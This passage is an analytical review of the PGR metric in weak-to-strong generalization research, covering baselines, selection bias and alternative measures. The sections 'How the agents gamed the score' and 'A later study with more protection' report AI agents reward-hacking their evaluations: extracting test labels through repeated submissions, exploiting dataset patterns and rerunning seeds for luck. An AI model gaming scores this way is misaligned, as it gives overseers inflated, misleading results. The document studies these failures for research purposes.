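Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they allow correct labels for scientific and evaluation purposes. The student doesn't train on these labels, but the experimenter uses them to train the ceiling model and to score the test. On this view, researchers use PGR to compare training methods on tasks with known answers, and a developer would then apply the best method to tasks whose answers aren't known.

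This is a good defence of PGR as an experimental measure, but it assumes that a method that works on the first kind of task will also work on the second. Burns and colleagues suggest that superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out than the ones in today's tests, because the pretraining data contains no examples of anyone using them. Even if someone could supply correct labels for such a task, ordinary finetuning might leave more of the model's ability unused than it does today, and the ceiling C would be a worse estimate.

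Correct labels are sometimes scarce rather than unavailable. Experts might be able to check 1,000 answers but not the 10,000 needed to train a ceiling. The experimenter could then measure W and S and report the absolute gain. If the student beat its supervisor, PGR would be at least (S − W) / (100 − W), because no ceiling can exceed 100%. If W were 60 and S were 75, PGR would be at least 0.375.

Experts can also supply the ground truth for a task that is too hard for the supervisor. Burns and colleagues compare their setup to "sandwiching", a proposal for testing oversight methods with both weak and strong humans. They suggest checking whether the results are similar when children supervise current models. The children would provide the weak labels, and adults could provide the correct labels used to train the ceiling model and to test the models.

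Burns and colleagues list estimating a model's errors without any labels as an open problem. A reliable method would let researchers estimate W and S on tasks that nobody can check, but they still couldn't estimate C, because training the ceiling model also requires correct labels.

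## Does a positive PGR show that the weak labels helped?

A positive PGR does not by itself show that the weak labels helped. If the ceiling is above the supervisor's score, a positive PGR shows that the student beat its supervisor, but the strong model may already have been better than the supervisor before it was finetuned. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 78 when simply prompted, the student scores 76 and the ceiling is 90. PGR is 16/30, or 0.53, which would count as a good result by the standards of the 2023 paper. Yet finetuning on the weak labels lowered the strong model's score by 2 points.

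PGR doesn't show the loss because its formula leaves out the untrained strong model's score. That score, Z, is the zero-shot baseline, which is the model's performance when prompted with no labelled examples and no finetuning. Substituting Z for the student's score gives a PGR of (78 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.60. Only the part of a student's PGR above that figure can be a gain from training, and here the student's 0.53 is below it.

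### Prompting in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues considered whether their PGRs were high because the strong models' knowledge was easy to bring out. They had found that a prompt with five correctly labelled examples could rival finetuning for the largest models, and they repeated the comparison on the same seven language tasks with labels from the weak supervisor. Prompting with weak labels worked worse than finetuning on them for small students but about as well or better for the largest, where finetuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

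A sceptic can conclude from this that the largest models hardly needed finetuning, and that prompting could account for much of their PGR. The weak labels would then do little more than show the model which of its abilities the experimenter wants. Burns and colleagues also think that weak labels bring out knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it anything new. The sceptic disagrees with them about whether this takes weak supervision or only a sensible prompt.

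The labels in the prompt did affect the results, since prompts with weak labels did worse than prompts with correct ones, and better supervisors gave better results. But the same pattern would appear if wrong labels were lowering a capable model's accuracy, so showing that the weak labels helped requires a comparison with zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot accuracy was much higher for the largest models, so the objection that the weak labels didn't help is strongest for the language results with the largest students, which also had the highest PGR.

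The chess results are direct evidence that weak labels can do harm. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, and the team wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to the position, in the same notation as those games. A model could therefore attempt a puzzle before any training on puzzles, by continuing the game. After five passes through 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the zero-shot baseline for their own size. The paper shows the drop in a graph but gives no figures for it. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size increased, while zero-shot accuracy rose, so the loss was probably greatest for the largest models.

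Burns and colleagues reply that their setup may overstate how well prompting works. They conjecture that seeing similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting works best on tasks to which a model assigns a high probability. If so, prompts might fail to bring out superhuman abilities where finetuning on weak labels still works. They leave testing this conjecture to future work.

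Their ImageNet experiment shows that weak labels can help when the strong model, here a DINO network, can't be prompted. An untrained probe on top of the network would get about 0.1% of images right, since there are 1,000 categories. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, so nearly all of its accuracy came from training on them. Measured from guessing, it recovered 95% of the accuracy that correct labels would have added. Its PGR, which is measured from AlexNet's accuracy, was 58%. But the experiment doesn't test the conjecture, because it has no prompted model to compare with the finetuned one.

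### Supervision gap recovered

The obvious repair is to count from Z instead of W. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, defined a score of this kind at about the same time as PGR and called it supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores of the same strong model on hard test questions. "Unsupervised" is its zero-shot score, "Easy" is its score after learning from easy questions, and "Hard" is its score after learning from hard ones. The researchers preferred the zero-shot score as the floor because in their experiments a large model with no supervision greatly outperformed a smaller model with supervision. Using the smaller model's score would have counted the large model's existing lead as a gain from the training data.

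This study's supervision is weak in a different sense from OpenAI's. Every label is meant to be correct, but the training questions are easier than the test questions. This represents the situation of a developer who can label school problems reliably but not research problems. In most experiments, the main model, Llama 2 70B, learned from eight or ten examples in its prompt. The team also trained linear probes and finetuned the model on 160 examples. For MMLU, they used the science, maths and computing questions, giving the model high-school examples and testing it on 603 college questions.

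| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | SGR on hard questions | SGR on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | school grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| MMLU | high school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA (trivia that combines several facts) | reasoning steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | reasoning steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

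Hase and colleagues report an SGR between 70% and 100% on hard questions. The ARC results are statistically significant, but those for MMLU and StrategyQA are not (p = 0.079 for both), although the paper describes them all as significant. The 95% intervals are also very wide. SGR has the same weakness as PGR, because it divides by a gap that may be small. On MMLU as a whole, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%. The results on all questions are more precise and support the main finding better, but they don't isolate the hard questions. SGR seems to fall when the examples are much easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

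The same form works for a weak-to-strong experiment, with S in place of "Easy", C in place of "Hard" and Z in place of "Unsupervised":

(S − Z) / (C − Z)

In the opening example, the new score is (76 − 78)/(90 − 78), or −0.17. The formula (P − q)/(1 − q) converts an existing PGR, P, to the new score, where q is the untrained model's own PGR. Here that gives (0.53 − 0.60)/0.40, or −0.17 again.

### Two floors, two questions

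In these illustrations, the student and the ceiling never change:

| W | Z | S | C | PGR | Score from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78 | 76 | 90 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| 60 | 50 | 76 | 90 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 60 | 76 | 90 | −0.40 | 0.53 |

A PGR of 0.53 can occur when the labels harmed the strong model or when they raised its score by 26 points. Labels can also help when the PGR is negative. With a supervisor at 80, for example, they raised the strong model from a zero-shot score of 60 to 76, which was still below its supervisor.

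PGR shows whether the student surpassed its supervisor. This matters for the problem that motivates the research, because a superhuman model that ends up at human level leaves most of its ability unused, however much the human labels improved it. The score from zero-shot shows whether supervision added anything to what the model would have done if simply prompted. A developer deciding whether to finetune needs both scores, since the student is only worth having if S is higher than both W and Z.

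The choice of floor doesn't change how training methods rank if they share a supervisor, a strong model and a ceiling, because the score rises linearly with S whichever floor is used. The zero-shot objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the confidence loss beat plain finetuning for the largest students, but it does cast doubt on how much either method achieved.

Using the zero-shot score as the baseline can also make the result noisier. In the opening example, this shrinks the gap from 30 points to 12, so the same error in the student's score changes the result two and a half times as much.

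### Experiments that report the untrained model

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives the puzzling example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor with 70% and ends up at 75%. This student starts below its supervisor and finishes above it, so the weak labels did help. Students also started below their supervisors on average in the paper's experiments, so measuring the gain from the student's accuracy before weak-label training, instead of from the supervisor's accuracy, raises the share of the gap recovered from 46% (the PGR) to 66%. In some individual pairs, the student may still have started above its supervisor.

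Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, also list the untrained model's score, and in all nine of their comparisons it was no higher than the supervisor's. They used Qwen2.5-3B to supervise Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. Unlike OpenAI's students, theirs learned from two sets of data, one with the supervisor's labels and the other with the correct labels that had trained the supervisor. An additional baseline, a strong model trained only on the correctly labelled set, makes it possible to separate the two. The ratios below follow from the published accuracies:

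| | ARC | QuaRTz | Math-mc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 54.02 | 81.25 | 61.74 |
| Strong model, untrained | 45.48 | 60.00 | 24.73 |
| Strong model, correct labels only | 56.04 | 83.47 | 62.90 |
| Student, correct and weak labels | 56.74 | 84.95 | 62.90 |
| Ceiling | 59.39 | 88.78 | 65.87 |
| PGR | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Score from untrained model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Score from correct labels only | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

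Math-mc, a set of maths problems, has the highest score when measured from the untrained model and the lowest when measured from the model trained on correct labels only. Training overall helped greatly there, but the weak labels added nothing to the correct ones. With better weak labels, produced by several weak models together, the student reached 65.00% on Math-mc, 2.1 points more than with correct labels only.

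The last row of ratios is tentative because the paper's text describes the additional baseline as training on the supervisor's labelled data, while the table's caption describes it as training on weak labels. The table also has no error bars, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

Pretraining can also change a student's score while the supervision stays the same. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students to predict which of two replies is more helpful or more harmless, starting from 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not beat their supervisor, but students from later ones did. In one setting, the accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results.

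So a rise in PGR may reflect what the strong model learned in pretraining more than anything about the labels. Yao and colleagues still needed labels of some kind, because they trained a new output layer on top of a frozen model, and such a layer gives no useful answers until it has been trained.

### The untrained model's score depends on the method

A zero-shot score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.7% on four-option high-school maths questions before weak-to-strong training, slightly worse than guessing, and 52.6% after training on a different dataset. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples, which are far too few to teach a model arithmetic. With a floor this low, PGR includes any gain from weak supervision that a better prompt would also have produced.

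One control is to show the model examples that teach only the format. Hase and colleagues wrote trivial multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny, and compared them with real training examples on MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples even though the format was the same, so the examples did more than teach the format. A prompt made of trivial examples would be a stricter floor for weak-to-strong experiments than a zero-shot prompt.

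Unsupervised training can raise the floor much further. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy on three benchmarks was often no better than guessing, even with a highly optimised prompt. They then had the pretrained model label the examples itself, using a method called internal coherence maximization. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it rules out simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being correct. On two of the three benchmarks, training on these labels matched training on correct ones. Using that result as the floor on those two benchmarks removes the gap that weak labels could recover, nearly all of which remains when prompting sets the floor.

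One of their experiments shows that even a PGR of 1 doesn't prove the weak labels helped. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and models were right 80% of the time, both with correct labels and with the unsupervised method. If we treat the humans as the weak supervisor, the unsupervised model has a PGR of (80 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 1, although it never saw a human label.

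The method needs a capable model. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports each model's gain over its own zero-shot baseline, both with unsupervised labels and with correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B gained almost as much from its own labels as from correct ones on every benchmark. On GlobalOpinionQA, the hardest dataset, smaller models recovered about half to two-thirds of the gain from correct labels. The unsupervised labels lowered the performance of one smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, below zero-shot on three of the four datasets.

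The unsupervised method also fails when the model has no information about the experimenter's preference. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. On such a task, even an inaccurate supervisor's labels could help, because they contain information about the preference that the model cannot get from the poems.

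## What happens when PGR is the target?

Researchers use PGR to choose between training methods, which inflates the PGR of the method they choose. One reason is that the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Another is that calculating PGR requires correct labels, so every choice based on it gives the method information that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

### The best of many scores

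Suppose an experimenter tries several equally good methods and reports the one with the highest PGR. The methods share a supervisor and a ceiling, so only the student's score varies. On a test of 1,000 items with accuracies near 80%, that score has a standard error of 1.26 points. If the errors are independent, the winner's PGR in this illustration is too high by these amounts on average:

| Methods tried | 20-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
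|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 2.05 |

If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, these figures would be about 30% lower. The inflation depends much more on the size of the gap than on the number of attempts, since a hundred times as many attempts only doubles it.

Usually the candidates differ in true accuracy, so the winner is partly better and partly lucky. Imagine 20 training runs that differ only in their seed. Their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 1.26 points. The run with the highest measured accuracy will score about 3 points above the average run. Just under 1.2 of those points are real and would appear again on a new test, while the rest are luck. Even the real part overstates what weak supervision can do, because the experimenter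 needed correct labels to find the best run.

Combining the scores of many attempts can reveal far more about the labels. In an extreme example, an experimenter submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for a balanced yes-or-no test of 1,000 items. About half the sets score slightly above 50% by chance. The experimenter keeps those, reverses every answer in the others, and takes a majority vote on each item. The vote gets about 79% of the items right, although no model has read the questions. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.63. On new questions, the same procedure would score 50%.

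### Stopping training at the best checkpoint

Burns and colleagues raised PGR by roughly 5 to 15 points by stopping training at the checkpoint with the best ground-truth accuracy, which is a mild case of selection on ground truth. They call it "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

Picking one of 16 checkpoints this way passes very little information from the labels to the student, at most four bits. That information is valuable because it shows when the supervisor's mistakes start to do harm, which is hard to tell from weak labels.

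Using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training helps less when a method copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, this added 15 points under plain finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Comparing the two methods at their best checkpoints would therefore have understated the benefit of the confidence loss by about 10 points.

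Choosing between methods causes the same problem as choosing between checkpoints. Burns and colleagues did not use GPT-4 during development, so it could not influence their choice of method for their best-known result, a median PGR of nearly 80% with GPT-4. But that median covers all 22 tasks, and only about half of them were held out, so the rest could have influenced the choice. A separate median for the held-out tasks would show whether this made a difference.

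### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. These agents are models that can run programs and act on the results without a person directing each step. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, worked in parallel, each in its own isolated environment. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

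The researchers removed the correct labels for the training and test data from the agents' environments. An agent could send its student's predictions to a server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time.

Wen and colleagues chose these models because the gap between them was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. A large gap is especially important when agents are trying to raise the score, because with a gap of 2 points, they could find it easier to resubmit until they got a high PGR by chance than to find a better method.

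The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Part of the test came from the same two collections as the training data, and part came from two other collections. The hand-tuned PGR of 0.23 was the best that two of the researchers achieved in a week with four existing approaches:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the weak labels the supervisor was confident about
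- training on labels from the strong model itself
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had big advantages over the people because they could invent methods instead of tuning old ones, and they worked many more hours. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would total 112 hours. The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving training examples different weights. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. Even so, they reached almost three times the human PGR, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

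One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses no correct labels in training. It first finds a signal inside the strong model that separates better replies from worse ones, and gives more weight to training examples where this signal agrees with the weak label. After a round of finetuning, it tries small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. It repeats this process with 16 seeds and combines the predictions. However, the agents developed their methods with feedback from the server, so the correct labels could still influence which steps they kept.

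### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised PGR in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision, a behaviour known as reward hacking. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The agents submitted only the student's predictions, so they could not change W or C, and every hack worked by raising S.

Some hacks exploited patterns in the data. The maths and coding tasks asked whether a proposed solution was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many language models so that one model's style would not give the answers away. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups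 contained more correct ones.

Methods based on such patterns also did well on the separate tests of harder problems, so those tests did not expose them. They could even beat the ceiling, because a method that sees all the solutions can count how often an answer appears across them, which a ceiling model that reads one solution at a time can't do.

On the coding task, agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them. Running the tests shows fairly directly whether a program works, but it bypasses both the supervisor and the student.

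Another hack was to train the same method with many seeds and keep the best result. In an extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next generation of models, picked the best seed again, and repeated this. Luck raises the measured S in every round. Any real advantage of the winning seed can also carry over to the next generation, but the agent needed ground-truth scores to find that seed.

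The most direct hack extracted correct labels from the server. An agent changed its prediction for only one test item and checked whether PGR went up or down. On a test of 1,000 items with a 20-point gap, for example, one more correct answer raises S by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label unless the server rounds the change away. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. Five items would barely change the score on a test of that size, but 1,001 submissions, a baseline plus one per item, would reveal every label.

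These hacks would not all fail the same check:

| Hack | Source of the higher S | Effect on new items built the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset patterns | how the researchers built the data | S stays high |
| Running the code | what the programs do | S stays high |
| Choosing seeds | luck and real differences between runs | S loses the part due to luck |
| Extracting labels | answers to particular test items | S loses the whole gain |

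Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks.

There are several likely reasons. Running the code requires no feedback from the server, and exploiting an obvious pattern in the data requires very little. Cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100 reduces luck's contribution to the best score by less than a quarter. An agent that extracts labels can save its submissions for the items it is most likely to get wrong.

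Anthropic argues that the hacks don't invalidate the results, because the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them. The researchers also chose chat preference for the main experiment because it was harder to hack than maths or code. These measures protect better against hacks that exploit data patterns or run code than against selection. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially made their test set a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is the highest score on that set, so it is probably too high. Luck alone is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23, since picking the best score from even 1,000 equally good methods would add only about 0.20 in the illustration with a 20-point gap.

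### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' ideas depended on the chat data by applying two of them to maths and code. They allowed themselves to tune each method's settings but not to add or remove parts. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second idea reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on code, so some of its success elsewhere may reflect what the model could already do without weak labels.

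The transfer results are the best evidence that the agents found something useful, because the agents had developed both ideas on a different task. If the researchers chose the settings by ground-truth scores, these PGRs also reflect some selection, but much less than the original 0.97 does. The drop to 0.47 shows that a PGR on one dataset can be a poor predictor of the PGR on another.

A trial on production data was less successful. The researchers used one idea to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, to predict which replies people found more helpful. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

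Anthropic describes the idea in this trial as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preference. The trial may therefore be weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The idea was to ask the strong model which reply was better, using several wordings and both orders, and then use its answers to estimate which weak labels were wrong. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they prompted the model in the wrong way, since it had to answer A or B without reasoning first. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them.

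Even a method that transfers well may fail once its student is in use. Burns and colleagues ask whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable if developers trained a chatbot to maximise its scores. The chatbot might learn to give replies that the reward model wrongly rates highly, and such replies may be too rare in an ordinary test to affect PGR. Burns and colleagues leave this question to future work.

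### A later study with more protection

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Their score resembles PGR, but it measures progress from the untrained model's score towards a perfect one. For each fault, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and the overall score fell to zero if results on any benchmark failed to improve. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitoring model read each method's code before training, and the agent had to write a description of the method and could not change that description after seeing the result.

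The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they count it as a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

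Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' best benchmark scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of about 150. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, shows that agents exploited the noise in these scores on purpose. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39, a rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true number of cheating attempts could be higher, since the count includes only those that the monitor caught.

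Noise also hid some of the damage from optimisation. The researchers rejected a method if it did clear harm to general abilities, but the tests were so small that a drop of about 11 points could be put down to chance. All ten of the reported methods passed, even though their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

A broader criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the weak-to-strong study as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric. They argue that people still have to judge whether the agents improved the property of interest or only the metric. They also expect optimisation to leave mostly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

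PGR has this problem too, even though a server can calculate it without any human judgement. The server gives the same credit for running a program as for learning from a weak supervisor, so the researchers had to notice that code was being run and then decide that this was a hack.

### Protecting the final result

The most useful protection is a final test set that nobody uses during development. The server can give feedback from one set of labelled items and keep another to test, only once, a method chosen beforehand. The difference between the two PGRs estimates how much selection inflated the first. If the researchers try several methods on the final set and report the best one, selection inflates that PGR too.

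*SpecBench* (2026) shows that visible tests can be a misleading measure of coding agents. Stronger and weaker models both came close to full marks on the tests they could see, and the difference between them appeared only on hidden tests. Stronger models' scores fell less on the hidden tests, though even the best model scored lower there than on the visible ones.

Fixing the seeds in advance and averaging over all of them prevents an agent from reporting only its luckiest run. For a method that combines 16 seeds, a single run uses all 16, so measuring how much its results vary requires several sets of 16.

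New datasets can expose methods that depend on patterns in the old one if researchers build them differently. The maths and coding shortcuts still worked on harder problems, so changing the difficulty is not enough. Running the code would work on almost any coding dataset, so someone also has to read the method and check that it uses the weak labels and the strong model as intended.

Publishing W, S and C from the final test shows how many points the method gained and whether the ceiling looks too low. Anthropic's agents could not change the ceiling, but researchers who train all three models can lower it by accident if they spend weeks tuning the student and train the ceiling model only once.

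## Which other measures have been proposed, and what do they answer?

Shi and colleagues describe PGR as a commonly adopted criterion for how well weak supervision brings out a strong model's potential. Some alternatives keep its form and change one part. Supervision gap recovered uses the zero-shot score as the floor, Goel and colleagues use a higher, combined ceiling, and a pooled ratio averages over tasks differently. Other measures cover what PGR does not measure, whichever floor and ceiling it uses.

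### Is weak supervision better than a few correct labels?

A weak supervisor usually learns its task from a small set of correct labels. Anyone who has those labels could skip the supervisor and finetune the strong model on them. PGR can't show which approach works better because its formula doesn't include the performance of a strong model finetuned on that small set.

Dong and colleagues compare the two with the outperforming ratio (OPR):

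OPR = ER of baseline / ER of student

ER is the excess risk, the expected squared error without label noise, as in the paper's version of PGR. The baseline is the strong model finetuned on the supervisor's correct labels. If OPR is below 1, finetuning on those labels gives a better model than weak supervision and uses less compute.

If the excess risks are 40 for the supervisor, 30 for the student and 20 for the ceiling, PGR is 0.5. OPR is then 1.5 if the baseline's excess risk is 45, but 0.8 if it is 24.

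Their theory shows when the two scores diverge. It covers regression where most of the error comes from noise in the correct labels. In their synthetic experiments, the student uses 100 features of the data and the supervisor uses 200, of which m are shared. The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels N more examples. If v is the variance of the label noise, and if both models' features are good enough to represent the task, then

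ER of student = v × [m + (100/N) × (200 − m)] / (n − 201)

The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the shared features and averages out most of the rest. With 401 correct labels and 2,000 weak ones, numbers chosen here for illustration, the theory gives these excess risks in units of v:

| Shared features | Supervisor | Baseline | Student | Ceiling | PGR | OPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
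| 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 3.4 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the student recovers more than half of the gap, but the same strong model does better with 401 correct labels and no supervisor.

In Dong and colleagues' simulations with 90 shared features, the student beat its supervisor but not the baseline. With 10 shared features, it beat both, given enough weak labels and a moderate number of correct ones. As they added more correct labels, the baseline eventually overtook the student, because the student still had errors caused by the limits of its supervisor's features.

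In an experiment on estimating ages from photographs, OPR and PGR both fell as the number of correct labels increased. Adding weak labels raised both, with diminishing returns.

Agrawal and colleagues' multiple-choice results allow a rough estimate of OPR for language models, using error rates in place of excess risk. If we take their baseline to be the strong model trained only on correct labels, OPR is 1.02 on ARC, 1.10 on QuaRTz and 1.00 on Math-mc. The ARC student had a PGR of 0.51 but made only about 2% fewer errors than the baseline, even though it had trained on the weak labels as well as the correct ones.

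OPR doesn't require a ceiling, so it is useful when correct labels are scarce. But a higher OPR doesn't always mean a better student. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the training labels, both OPR and PGR rose. In their theory, noise increases the student's error, but it increases the baseline's and supervisor's errors by a larger proportion.

Noise in the test labels also affects OPR, but it cancels out of PGR. If the excess risks are 30 for the baseline and 20 for the student, OPR is 1.5. Noise that adds 40 to both measured errors changes the ratio to 70/60, or 1.17. Such noise pulls OPR towards 1 but not past it, so on a noisy test, whether OPR is above 1 is more reliable than how far above 1 it is.

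### How large is the improvement itself?

The absolute gain, S − W, measures this directly but doesn't account for how much gain was possible. Its theoretical advantage over PGR is that, under some conditions, researchers can calculate a lower bound on it without any correct labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved this in 2024 for regression with squared error. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate the result:

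error of student ≤ error of supervisor − disagreement

The disagreement is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7.

The proof requires three things:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
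- The true function is in that set.
- The student matches the weak labels as closely as the set allows.

The result then follows from geometry. The student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least a right angle, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

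The second condition is the hardest to meet. In Li and Cai's example, the student can't represent one component of the correct answer. Their second supervisor has that component exactly right, so the student loses it in training. The two models disagree by 1 unit of squared error, but the student's error is 1 unit higher than the supervisor's instead of at least 1 unit lower. Charikar and colleagues also have a version for when the true function is outside the set, which adds error terms that shrink as the ceiling improves and the number of weak labels grows.

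Yao and colleagues extend the result to a measure based on KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. On 100 synthetic tasks, the gain roughly equaled the disagreement, which supports the theory. However, a language model fully finetuned to answer yes-or-no questions doesn't meet the theory's conditions.

Disagreement between the student and the supervisor also sets an upper limit on the gain. For accuracy, this limit needs no special conditions, because the two scores can differ only through questions the models answer differently. If the supervisor scores 70% and the two agree on 95% of the questions, the student must score between 65% and 75%. Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for the loss used to train classifiers. They point out that weak-to-strong training reduces the disagreement that any improvement depends on.

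### Which errors did the student correct?

A student's score combines its accuracy on two groups of questions. Let k be the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student keeps, and f the share of the supervisor's mistakes that it fixes. Then, with scores as fractions,

S = W × k + (1 − W) × f

In this illustration, the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the ceiling gets 900:

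| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the supervisor was right | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the supervisor was wrong | 40% | 51.7% |
| Mistakes fixed | 120 | 155 |
| New mistakes | 35 | 70 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| PGR | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Student B fixes more mistakes but makes twice as many new ones. Someone replacing a supervisor that users already rely on might prefer student A, while someone looking for signs that the strong model uses its own knowledge would be more interested in B.

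The two rates have to be read together. On a yes-or-no test, a student that guesses at random fixes half of its supervisor's mistakes but also loses half of the right answers. The better the supervisor, the larger the share of mistakes a student must fix to make up for the right answers it loses. A student that keeps 95% of the right answers needs to fix 7.5% of the mistakes to match a supervisor that scores 60%, but 45% to match one that scores 90%. A better supervisor also makes fewer mistakes, so the estimate of f is less precise. With 100 mistakes in the test, its standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points.

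OpenAI's 2023 experiments measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student gives the same answer as its supervisor. On a yes-or-no test, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so agreement A equals

A = W × k + (1 − W) × (1 − f)

Anyone who knows W, S and A can solve the two equations for k and f. Student A agrees with its supervisor on 84.5% of the questions and student B on 77.5%. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

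S − A = (1 − W) × (2f − 1)

so agreement falls below the student's accuracy exactly when the student fixes more than half of the mistakes. OpenAI saw this in a handful of the cases where its confidence loss worked best. Those students matched the ground truth better than they matched their supervisor, although they had trained only on the supervisor's labels.

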